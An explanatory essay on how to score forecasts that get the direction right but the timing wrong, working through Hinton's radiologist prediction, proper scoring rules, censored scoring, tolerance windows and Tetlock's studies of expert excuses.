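# How to credit forecasters who are right about direction but wrong about timing

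## The problem and the basic tools of scoring

Forecast evaluation compares forecasts with what later happened, to judge the forecasts or the people who made them. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) credits atmospheric scientists with much of the methodology. The methods suit the weather well because a forecast of rain for tomorrow can be checked tomorrow, and another forecast follows the day after. Forecasts about technology are fewer and run for years or decades, and quite often the forecaster is right about what would happen but wrong about when.

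Some forecasts about artificial intelligence have put events too early and others too late. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said that "People should stop training radiologists now". According to the transcript in *Is the singularity near*, he called it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, then added "It might be ten years". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. The pooled forecast gave even odds of AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by around 2050, which turned out to be decades too late.

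The number of active radiologists in the United States rose by about 10% in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, cites an American College of Radiology projection that the workforce will grow steadily through 2055. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400 while its radiology department adopted more than 250 AI models, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that Hinton told Lohr he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, and that he had been speaking only of image analysis.

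### The parts of a forecast

Whether to accept that verdict depends on what he forecast. A remark like his combines a direction, a date, a size (how much change would count), a condition under which it holds, and a degree of confidence. Any of these can be right while the others are wrong.

Hinton was right about the direction, since machines did gain on radiologists at reading images. His date was 2021, with 2026 as a fallback. The size of the predicted gain is the hardest part to score because "do better than radiologists" can mean several things. Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. If the phrase means one disease on one kind of image, the forecast came true within about a year. If it means reading whatever image comes in, the forecast had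 not come true by 2021, or for some time afterwards. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test on 50 difficult cases, radiologists beat five general-purpose AI models of that year on each of CT, MRI and plain X-rays. Newer models have replaced those five, so the test is only weak evidence about the ten-year version of the forecast. If the phrase means that hospitals would need fewer radiologists, the forecast was wrong, because that need grew over the decade.

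That last reading adds conditions that Hinton did not state. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Diagnosis takes up only about a third of a radiologist's time. The economist Joshua Gans, who was present in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task from his prescription that training should stop. The prediction lay within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription also depends on assumptions about law, insurance and demand for scans, much of which lay outside his expertise.

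"Completely obvious" sounds like 90% confidence or more. "It might be ten years" suggests somewhat less, but we can't tell how much less because he gave no number.

A forecast without a date, such as "AI will outdo radiologists eventually", can hardly be proved wrong, because if it has not happened by 2026 or 2040, it may still happen later. It also cannot be scored, because it gives no probability to anything one could observe by a given day. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades testing expert predictions, observes that public debate offers "lots of rhetorical cover for concealing forecasting failures" (Tetlock (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*). Leaving out the date is among the most effective ways to conceal such failures.

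A bare date such as "2021" can be proved wrong, but it hides how sure the forecaster was. One person may mean that the event is nearly certain by then, another that 2021 is the middle of a range from 2018 to 2040. If the event happens in 2023, the first has made a serious mistake and the second has done fairly well, although both gave the same date. In *Proper scoring rules*, Ziegel points out that a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty and recommends a probability distribution over the possible outcomes.

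Scoring a forecast therefore requires a question with a date and a test, and a probability for the answer. For radiology, the question might be: "By the end of 2021, will an AI system read a general mix of radiology images more accurately than board-certified radiologists?" A question's resolution is the moment it gets its agreed answer, and this one resolves "no". Without agreed wording, critics test a forecast against whatever evidence is available. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) sets Hinton's remark beside a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, although technologists take the images and radiologists interpret them.

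### Scoring a stated probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% to an event that did not happen scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what did happen. Higher scores, meaning those closer to zero, are better. The same forecaster gave 10% to "no", so they score ln 0.1 = −2.30.

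| Probability stated | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it does not | Log score, if it happens | Log score, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | −0.36 | −1.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

Conventions differ between authors. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared gaps for both "yes" and "no", which doubles the Brier score, and put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

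Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. If they report 70%, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If they report 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse, and reporting 50% also gives 0.25. Scoring the gap between probability and outcome without squaring it rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70%, but only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Anyone who judges pundits by how boldly they called the right result is using a similar rule.

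The two proper scores penalize confident mistakes differently. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, but the log score has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. The two scores can therefore rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose one forecaster says 50% on each of five questions, while another gives 99% to the correct answer four times and 1% to it once. The second forecaster has the better average Brier score, 0.20 against 0.25, but the worse average log score, −0.93 against −0.69. The better choice of score depends on how much harm a confident mistake does. Two of the best-known forecasting sites have chosen differently. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

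Calibration is a property of a whole record. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, for example 14 times out of 20. A single remark about radiologists can be neither calibrated nor uncalibrated. Calibration alone also doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 60 of 200 questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who answers 30% to every question is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 resolve "yes", and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 do. That forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Gneiting and Raftery call this second quality sharpness, and say forecasters should aim to be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

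They also insist that scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of questions, a condition people often ignore when they compare pundits. Some places and seasons have more predictable weather than others, so a better score may only mean an easier climate. In the same way, a forecaster who answers "will there be a new AI model next month?" will look better than one who tries to predict the year of a scientific breakthrough.

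### Comparing two forecasters

The likelihood ratio measures how far a result favours one forecaster over another who answered the same question. It is the probability that one gave to what happened, divided by the probability that the other gave. Suppose Ana put 90% on the radiology question above and Bo put 30%. It resolved "no", to which Ana had given 10% and Bo 70%, so the ratio is 0.7 / 0.1 = 7 in Bo's favour. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now hold odds of 7 to 1 that Bo's picture is the better one. Someone who had started at 2 to 1 for Ana should end at 7 to 2 for Bo.

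The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the two log scores (here −0.36 + 2.30 = 1.94, which is ln 7 apart from rounding). The statistician I. J. Good, who pointed this out in 1952, called the logarithm the weight of evidence.

Over several questions the ratios multiply, so three results like this one would seem to give 7 × 7 × 7 = 343. But multiplying is valid only if each forecaster gives each probability taking into account the answers to the earlier questions. If the radiology question were split into separate ones for CT, MRI and X-ray, a single fact, that AI progressed more slowly than Ana thought, might determine the answers to all three. If Ana had learned the CT answer before giving her probability for MRI, she would have moved it much closer to Bo's, and the second ratio would have been not much above 1. Forecasts about AI tend to be correlated in this way, so a long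 list of hits or misses may provide little more evidence than one or two.

### Superforecasters, credit and weight

The largest test of whether some people are reliably better at forecasting was a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Five academic teams competed. According to Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions on geopolitical and economic questions, such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the project put its top 2% into elite teams after the first year, and these teams outperformed every other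 group. Their members, called superforecasters, were generalists with a top record on short-range questions. *Book Review* (2016), an essay on Tetlock's book about them, puts their number at sixty, out of about 2,800 people who had signed up.

The best of 2,800 forecasters may just have been lucky. If all of them had answered eleven yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, we would expect one or two to get every answer right (2,800 / 2¹¹ ≈ 1.4). Lucky winners should fall back towards the average the following year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that the superforecasters did not, two years running. This may be partly because they worked in elite teams, whose members shared news and questioned each other more than people in other groups did. But Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) provide evidence beyond these teams.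 They followed 743 participants over 199 events and two years, and described forecasting skill as "surprisingly consistent over time".

That consistency connects credit with weight, which discussions of forecasters tend to confuse. Credit is a judgment of how good a past forecast was, while weight is how far a forecaster's present opinion should move one's own. Credit can justify weight only to the extent that the skill that earned it persists and carries over to the new question. The tournament shows that skill persists from one batch of questions to the next, where the questions are of the same kind and close within two years at most. It does not show that the same people are better than others at judging what AI will do by 2060. Nor does a poor forecast always justify giving a forecaster little weight on other questions. Hinton deserves little credit for the date he put on radiology, but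 the mistake lay largely in what he assumed about hospitals, and it would be a poor reason to ignore him on how neural networks learn.

Applying this to forecasts about advanced AI is difficult for two reasons. First, some forecasts missed their date, either because it passed without the event or because the event came long before it. When Hinton says he had the direction right, he is asking for partial credit, which a Brier or log score on a single yes-or-no question doesn't give. If the question resolves "no" at the end of 2021, a forecast gets the same score whether the event happens in 2022 or never. Second, the date of some forecasts has not come yet. Someone who gives a 20% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 has no score on that question today, and neither does someone who gives a 0.1% chance.

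## Scoring a forecast about a date, before and after the event

Suppose that at the end of 2024 three people forecast the same technical breakthrough. Each gives one probability that it will have happened by the end of 2028, another for 2032 and a third for 2036. We call them Early, Late and Never, after their views.

| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 90% | 95% |
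| Late | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Never | 1% | 2% | 3% |

The breakthrough comes at the end of 2031. Early expected it too soon, while Late and Never thought it improbable even by 2036, so most people would say Early's forecast was the best of the three. The 2028 question, which resolved "no", gives the opposite ranking, with Brier scores of 0.49 for Early, 0.0025 for Late and 0.0001 for Never. Anyone who checked the forecasts only in January 2029 would remember Never as the best forecaster.

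### Adding up the dates

The simplest remedy is to score all three dates and add up the results.

| | 2028 (no) | 2032 (yes) | 2036 (yes) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.50 |
| Late | 0.0025 | 0.7225 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| Never | 0.0001 | 0.9604 | 0.9409 | 1.90 |

Early now does best by a wide margin. This sum is the ranked probability score, which Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, traces to a 1969 paper by Epstein. The documentation of a software package, scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, gives the formula in terms of cumulative probabilities:

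RPS = (F₁ − o₁)² + (F₂ − o₂)² + … + (Fₖ − oₖ)²

Here F₁ is the stated probability that the event happens by the first date, and o₁ is 1 if it has happened by then and 0 otherwise. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) explain in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that a sum of proper scores is itself proper.

The score grows with the distance between forecast and outcome. Early would have scored 0.10 if the breakthrough had come by 2028, scores 0.50 for an arrival in 2029–32, and would have scored 1.30 for 2033–36 and 2.20 for anything later. Never's scores fall across the same outcomes, from 2.88 to almost zero.

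Neither the log score nor a Brier score taken over separate periods behaves like this. Suppose a fourth forecaster says 5%, 25% and 30%. This forecaster and Early both give 20% to 2029–32, when the event happened, but Early puts 70% on the period just before it, while the fourth forecaster puts 70% on "after 2036 or never". Both have a log score of ln 0.20 = −1.61. Both also have a Brier score of 1.135 over the four periods, because they missed by the same amounts in a different order. Early's ranked probability score is 0.50, and the fourth forecaster's is 1.06.

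Three dates are a coarse grid. With more and more dates the sum becomes an integral, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an event at time y it is

CRPS = ∫ F(t)² dt up to y, plus ∫ (1 − F(t))² dt from y onwards.

For each year before the event, the forecaster's penalty grows by the square of the probability they gave to the event having happened by then. For each year after it, the penalty grows by the square of the probability they gave to the event not having happened yet. The total is in years, which makes it easier to interpret than a Brier score.

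The second integral can grow without limit in forecasts about technology, where a forecaster may think an event will never happen. If they give "never" a 90% chance, the probability they assign to the event having happened by any given date is at most 10%. If it does happen, their penalty grows by at least 0.81 for every year afterwards. Pic and colleagues therefore state that the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, which excludes any forecast that gives "never" a positive probability. Ending the integral at a closing date fixed in advance avoids the problem, and Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026) give this version of the formula in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*.

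If scoring closes in 2036 and each forecaster's probability rises in a straight line between the stated dates, the scores are 2.5 years for Early, 3.2 for Late and 4.8 for Never. The order is the same as before, but Early's lead over Late is much smaller. The three-date sum included only one date before the breakthrough, the end of 2028. Over the next three years, Early's probability rose from 70% to 85% without a breakthrough, and those years account for 1.8 of Early's 2.5. If the breakthrough had come at the end of 2032, Late would have scored better than Early on the continuous score, but the three-date sums would have been the same.

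So the choice of dates can decide a close contest. The closing date matters too, since each further year after 2036 would worsen Late's score by up to 0.49 and barely change Early's. Someone who picks the dates after seeing the outcome can favour whichever forecaster they like.

Researchers disagree about whether a near miss deserves credit. Wheatcroft argues against using the ranked probability score for football, where its supporters say that a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. In two simulation experiments, the log score identified the perfect forecasts faster than the ranked probability score or the Brier score. Wheatcroft also cites the statistician Bernardo, who argued in 1979 that only the probability placed close to the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Murphy, however, recommended in 1970 that anyone scoring ordered outcomes at least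 report the ranked probability score alongside the Brier score.

The football result is good evidence about football, where matches are plentiful and each has three possible outcomes. For dates, I think the choice depends on the purpose, though people often confuse the two purposes.

The log score is better for judging whose picture of the world was more probable, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the weight of evidence for one over the other. The ranked probability score better reflects how much a mistake harms the people who relied on the forecast. For example, a ministry that prepared for 2028 and had to wait until 2031 has lost less than one that made no preparations.

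### Scoring before the event has happened

At the end of 2028, people knew only that the breakthrough had not happened yet, not that it was three years away. Statisticians in survival analysis, who study the time until an event such as a death or a mechanical failure, routinely face this situation. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, they know only that the patient survived at least that long, and they call the record right-censored. A forecast of a date for an event that has not yet happened is censored in the same sense.

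A forecast can still be scored before the event happens, because each forecaster gave "not yet" a probability. Early gave it 30%, Late 95% and Never 99%. The likelihood ratio between Late and Early is 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2 to 1 in Late's favour. The breakthrough then arrives in 2029–32. Early had given that period 20%, Late 10% and Never 1%, so the final ratio between Early and Late is 2 to 1 in Early's favour.

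| | "Not yet" at end of 2028 | Arrival in 2029–32, given "not yet" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30% | 66.7% | 20% |
| Late | 95% | 10.5% | 10% |
| Never | 99% | 1.0% | 1% |

Each figure in the middle column comes from a division, such as 20 / 30 for Early. In the second stage Early beats Late by 66.7 / 10.5, or 6.3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios from the two stages gives (0.30 / 0.95) × 6.33 = 2, the same ratio as before. This works because the second probability takes the first result into account.

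*Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* interprets a difference in log scores as the winnings from betting according to one forecaster's probabilities at prices set by another's. Someone who spread $100 over the four periods according to Early's probabilities, at Late's prices, would have held bets worth about $32 at the end of 2028 and collected $200 in 2031.

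It was therefore reasonable to favour Late over Early in January 2029 and to reverse that preference three years later. On the straight-line assumption, Late's lead would have grown to 5.8 to 1 by the end of 2031, just before the breakthrough eliminated it.

If the event hadn't happened by the end of 2036, Late would have led Early by 14 to 1, but Never would have led Late by only 1.4 to 1. Twelve years without the event can discredit someone who expected it soon, but it barely distinguishes someone who expects it in the 2040s from someone who thinks it will never come.

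The general formula is the censored log score:

S = δ · log f(y) + (1 − δ) · log(1 − F(c))

If the event has happened by the closing date c, δ is 1 and the score is the log of the probability density at y, the date it happened. Where forecasters give probabilities for whole periods, the probability of the period replaces the density. If the event has not happened by c, δ is 0 and the score is the log of the probability that it would not happen by c. At the end of 2028, Early scores ln 0.30 = −1.20 and Late scores ln 0.95 = −0.05.

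*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proved that this score is proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) proved that a version of it is strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities get the best expected score. Rindt and colleagues assume that the cut-off is independent of when the event would have happened, given the facts the forecast takes into account. This holds if the closing date is fixed in advance, but not if a forecasting site closes a question early because the event looks imminent.

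Other scores that look just as natural may not be proper. *Countdown Regression*, a 2018 paper on predicting survival times, proposed a censored version of the CRPS and described it as proper, but Rindt and colleagues showed that it is not. If the event has happened, the score penalises any doubt the forecaster had that it would happen by later dates, but if it has not, the score ignores the forecast for those dates.

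The same problem arises with the three dates in the example. Suppose a referee scores everyone at the end of 2028, using every question whose answer is known by then. If the breakthrough has come, all three questions have resolved "yes" and count. If it hasn't, only the 2028 question counts. The probabilities for 2032 and 2036 therefore affect the score only if the answer is "yes", so a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by putting both at 100%. Late expects a penalty of 0.108 after honestly reporting 5%, 15% and 30%, but only 0.048 after reporting 5%, 100% and 100%. The referee can remove this incentive by scoring only the 2028 question at the end of 2028, whichever way it resolved.

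Jonkers and colleagues generalize that remedy by censoring the forecast in the same way as the outcome before scoring it. At the end of 2028 the outcome is either a date up to then or "not yet", so everything the forecaster said about later years is reduced to a single probability of "not yet". The drawback is that two people who agree about the years up to 2028 get the same score, however much they disagree about the 2030s.

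In *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues (2022) find that the censored log score can stop being proper if some cases end neither in the event nor in a cut-off. Such cases drop out of the expected score, so a forecast that understates the chance of "never" can score better than the true probabilities. Anyone who scores only forecasts that have come true or been proved wrong makes a similar mistake, which works against people like Never. Giving each question a closing date, and scoring the ones still open at that date, avoids this.

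In their simulations, the censored log score still performed well and separated good models from bad ones. But they recommend at least 50 to 100 cases for a reliable evaluation, and few people have made that many dated forecasts about AI.

### Why a tolerance window misleads

A more obvious way to credit near misses is to count a forecast as right if the event falls within a year of the predicted date. If the forecast gives probabilities for each year, the scorer can add up the probabilities for the year of the event and the years just before and after it, then take the logarithm of the total.

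Scoring a forecast by the log of the probability it gave to the years within one year of the event rewards false confidence. Suppose the true chances are 25%, 50% and 25% over three successive years, and a forecaster accurately reports them. If the event comes in the middle year, the window covers all three years and the score is ln 1 = 0. If it comes in the first or last year, the window covers only 75% of the probability and the score is ln 0.75 = −0.288. These two cases are equally likely, so the expected score is −0.144. Someone who claims to be certain of the middle year always gets 0, since every possible outcome is within a year of it.

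The ranked probability score has no such flaw. On the same three years, honesty expects a penalty of 0.375 and false certainty expects 0.5.

Windows of this kind were in use for years. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, a series of flu forecasting contests in which teams predict, among other things, the week when the season will peak. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* explains that if the peak came in week 10 in that season's contest, the organisers added up the probabilities a team had given to weeks 9 to 11. Supporters of the window argued that it measured accuracy that mattered in practice.

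Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, showed how a forecaster could exploit the score. In one example, the forecaster gives the peak a 60% chance of coming in week 2, a 20% chance of week 3, and the remaining 20% to weeks 4 to 6. The best report under the window puts about 91% on week 3, about 9% on week 5, and nothing on week 2. Probability placed on week 3 also earns credit if the peak comes in week 2, because the window includes neighbouring weeks. But a health official who read that forecast would prepare for a peak in week 3, when the forecaster believes week 2 is the most likely.

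Bracher then applied the trick to forecasts that a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the 2016/17 season. The altered forecasts scored better on all seven targets, and the average score for the peak week rose from −0.48 to −0.43. Bracher strongly doubted that any team had deliberately gamed the score, but pointed out that teams often tune their models automatically to improve their official score, which could have the same effect without anyone noticing. From the 2019/20 season, FluSight counted only the probability of the correct bin, according to *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the change to Bracher's work and the published reply to it.

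The window is improper because it moves with the outcome. The question "Will it happen between 2030 and 2032?" also covers three years, but its limits are fixed, so a Brier or log score on it is proper. Its weakness is that an arrival just outside the limits, in January 2033, counts as a plain miss.

### The double penalty

If a weather model predicts a storm for three o'clock and it arrives at four, an hour-by-hour comparison records a false alarm at three and a miss at four. Haiden and Lledó (2023), in *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, call this the double penalty. The error is twice that of a forecast with no storm, although the forecast with the storm is more useful. As Skok and Pic (2026) explain in *A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, a forecast therefore scores better if it omits an event than if it puts the event slightly out of place.

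The same problem arises in training AI weather models. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) shows that a model trained to minimise squared error learns to smooth out features it cannot place exactly, so its forecasts lack realistic detail.

The double penalty applies to forecasts of dates whenever the questions ask whether something will happen during a period instead of by the end of it. Early, Late and Never would receive the following Brier scores on such questions.

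| | During 2025–28 (no) | During 2029–32 (yes) | During 2033–36 (no) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.0025 | 1.13 |
| Late | 0.0025 | 0.81 | 0.0225 | 0.84 |
| Never | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |

Early drops from first place to last, behind someone who gave the breakthrough a 3% chance by 2036. Early's penalty is 0.49 for the false alarm in the first period and 0.64 for the miss in the second. With "by" questions, Early is penalized only for the first period, because the 70% probability by 2028 is included in the 90% by 2032.

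Both sums are proper, but different proper scores often rank forecasters differently when all of them are some way from the truth. Anyone who wants a near miss to score better than a far one should ask "by" questions.

Meteorologists cannot usually do that, because storms come and go and there are many of them. They have instead developed neighbourhood methods, which compare forecast and observation over a window of space, time or both. The window builds into the score an allowance similar to the one working forecasters make. Ebert (2009), in *A framework for neighbourhood verification of high resolution spatial forecasts*, observes that forecasters do not take a model's output literally. They may know from experience that a model gets the timing of rain right to within one or two hours, and so read it as "at about this time".

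The best known is the fractions skill score. For each window it takes the fraction of the forecast that shows rain, P, and the fraction of the observations that does, Q, and then computes

FSS = 1 − Σ(P − Q)² / (ΣP² + ΣQ²)

A score of 1 means a perfect match and 0 a complete mismatch. For a one-hour storm and a three-hour sliding window, a forecast that is one hour off scores 0.67, one that is two hours off scores 0.33, and one that is three hours off scores 0, the same as forecasting no storm. With a one-hour window, any timing error gives a score of 0.

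Ebert tried the method on a forecast of thunderstorms near Brisbane in November 2008, chosen because it looked good to the human eye. The model had put the rain slightly too far east. On a traditional measure, where 1 is perfect, the forecast scored 0.27 for rain of any intensity and 0.15 for heavy rain. By the fractions skill score, it was useful for light rain at every scale and for heavy rain at scales of 45 km and above. Ebert used only spatial windows in that test, so it is not evidence about timing errors.

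The fractions skill score smooths the forecast and the observations in the same way, whereas the FluSight window smoothed only the forecast. Pic and colleagues prove that a proper score remains proper if one applies the same transformation to the forecast and the observations before comparing them. Neighbourhood methods can therefore be proper, although not all are.

There is some doubt about how well neighbourhood scores work, even for weather. *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect* (2026) starts by noting that nobody had established whether they all handle the double penalty equally well. In one of the methods Ebert describes, widening the window makes both hits and false alarms more likely. The window also has to suit the use, since an hour's error in a storm warning may be harmless to a farmer but serious for an airport.

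### A single date, or no probability

All of these scores require probabilities, which many of the best-known forecasts about AI don't include. For a forecaster who gave only a date, the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. A forecast of "end of 2028" for the breakthrough of 2031 scores 3 years, compared with 2.5 for Early.

Whether that is fair depends on what the date stood for. Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 60% chance that an event happens in 2030 and a 40% chance that it happens in 2060. Their median is 2030 and their mean is 2042. A forecaster who expects to be judged on absolute error should say 2030, and one who expects to be judged on squared error should say 2042. If the event happens in 2030, the first forecast will look exactly right and the second will look twelve years too late, even though both forecasters had the same beliefs.

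The log score is harsher. Taken literally, a bare date gives zero probability to every other date, so the score is minus infinity unless the date is exactly right. FluSight avoided this by cutting scores off at −10, but *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that the cut-off makes the score improper.

In practice, critics supply the probabilities that forecasters leave out. If "by 2028" meant a 50% chance, the lack of a breakthrough by the end of 2028 favoured Late over that forecaster by 1.9 to 1. If it meant 90%, the ratio was 9.5 to 1. Nobody can calculate a ratio for a forecast that says only "eventually".

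## When "I was only early" is a fair defence

A forecaster who gave probabilities for several dates does not need the defence of being "only early", because the ranked probability score already penalises a near miss less than a far one. The people who use this defence gave a single date or none, and they usually offer it after the date has passed. Tetlock, the psychologist who studied superforecasters, has collected much of the evidence on how experts use it.

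### How experts explain a failed forecast

Over almost twenty years, Tetlock asked 284 people to forecast political and economic events. Their professions included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", and by 2003 they had made 82,361 forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and each expert divided ten points among them. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat someone who gave every outcome one chance in three.

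Tetlock published the full results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, but two earlier papers had already looked at what experts say when they turn out to be wrong. The 1998 paper is subtitled "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". Experts readily agreed that history had nearly gone another way when this helped defend one of their forecasts, but resisted the same argument when it challenged their account of the past. Tetlock (1999), *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, followed experts as their forecasts of real events came true or failed, including forecasts about the future of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. Bet On It's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence* gives "The Soviet Union will collapse by 1993" as an example of this kind of prediction. Experts who had been wrong found reasons why the failure did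 not count, and kept much of their confidence.

Tetlock calls these reasons belief-system defences. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, lists seven:

- the question was not a fair test, for instance because a condition behind the forecast never held;
- an improbable shock intervened;
- the event almost happened;
- the event will still happen, and only the timing was off;
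- politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast;
- it was the right mistake to make, given the stakes;
- it was bad luck.

Someone who expected Quebec to leave Canada by 1997 could say that it almost did, since 49.4% voted for sovereignty in the 1995 referendum, and that it still will. Forecasters in Tetlock's study often defended their failed predictions as near misses. But as Collins observes, almost nobody suggested forgiving a rival's failed prediction for the same reason.

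Tetlock divided experts into two types, borrowed from an essay by Isaiah Berlin: hedgehogs, who interpret the world through one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Hedgehogs used the defences more than foxes did, especially after serious mistakes, and changed their minds less. After a failed forecast, hedgehogs revised their probabilities by only 19% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability given new evidence), while foxes revised theirs by 59%. After a successful forecast, according to LeCompte, the figures were 80% for hedgehogs and 60% for foxes.

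For example, suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory that gives some event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the event does not happen, the expert's confidence should fall to 36%. A typical fox would end up at about 54% and a typical hedgehog at about 72%. If the next forecast has the same odds and comes true, the hedgehog's confidence rises to 85%. After one miss and one hit, the hedgehog is more confident than at the start, although that confidence should have fallen to 63%.

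### Giving partial credit

The excuses may still be true. A referendum lost by about one percentage point really is close. So Tetlock rescored the forecasts with what he called fuzzy-set adjustments, in which an event that almost happened, or may still happen, can have a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a hedgehog gave 90% to an event that did not happen and a fox gave it 60%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36. If the scorer accepts that the event came close and codes it as 0.3 instead of 0, the scores become (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 and (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09. The hedgehog's score improves more but is still worse than the fox's. They tie only if the scorer codes the outcome as 0.75, which treats an event that did not happen as three-quarters true. If only the hedgehog gets the allowance, coding the outcome as 0.3 is enough for a tie.

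Tetlock's data gave a similar result. Partial credit narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, since hedgehogs had more misses to forgive, but LeCompte reports that only implausibly large adjustments closed it. Foxes also stayed ahead when Tetlock gave extra credit for bold forecasts that came true, adjusted for question difficulty, or allowed for the "right mistake".

Some hedgehogs objected that the questions closed too soon to show the long trends they had identified. If they had only been early, they should have done better on longer questions, but hedgehogs' long-range forecasts were notably weak. Collins adds that the hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few of them could be right about the long run. A twenty-year project cannot rule out that one of those few will be proved right in fifty years, but it doesn't help identify which one.

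### How much a correct direction is worth

Some commentators predict a stock market crash every year and claim credit when one happens. Since the 1950s, American share prices have fallen by a fifth or more from a peak roughly once every six or seven years. If the chance of such a crash is 15% in any year, regardless of what happened the year before, the chance of at least one rises quickly with the number of years allowed.

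| Time left open | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a crash | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% | 96% |

Someone who says "a crash is coming" and waits twenty years will be right 96% of the time without knowing anything about markets. Even if they were certain of a crash, the likelihood ratio in their favour would be only 1 / 0.96, or 1.04.

Putting a date on a warning makes it informative, but a forecaster who keeps repeating the warning gradually loses the benefit. Suppose one commentator gives a 60% chance of a crash every year and another always gives the base rate of 15%. If the crash comes in the first year, the first commentator leads by 4 to 1. If it comes in the second, the lead is (0.4 × 0.6) / (0.85 × 0.15), or 1.9 to 1. By the third year the lead is gone. If the crash comes in the fifth year, the first commentator trails by 5 to 1, despite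 having predicted it.

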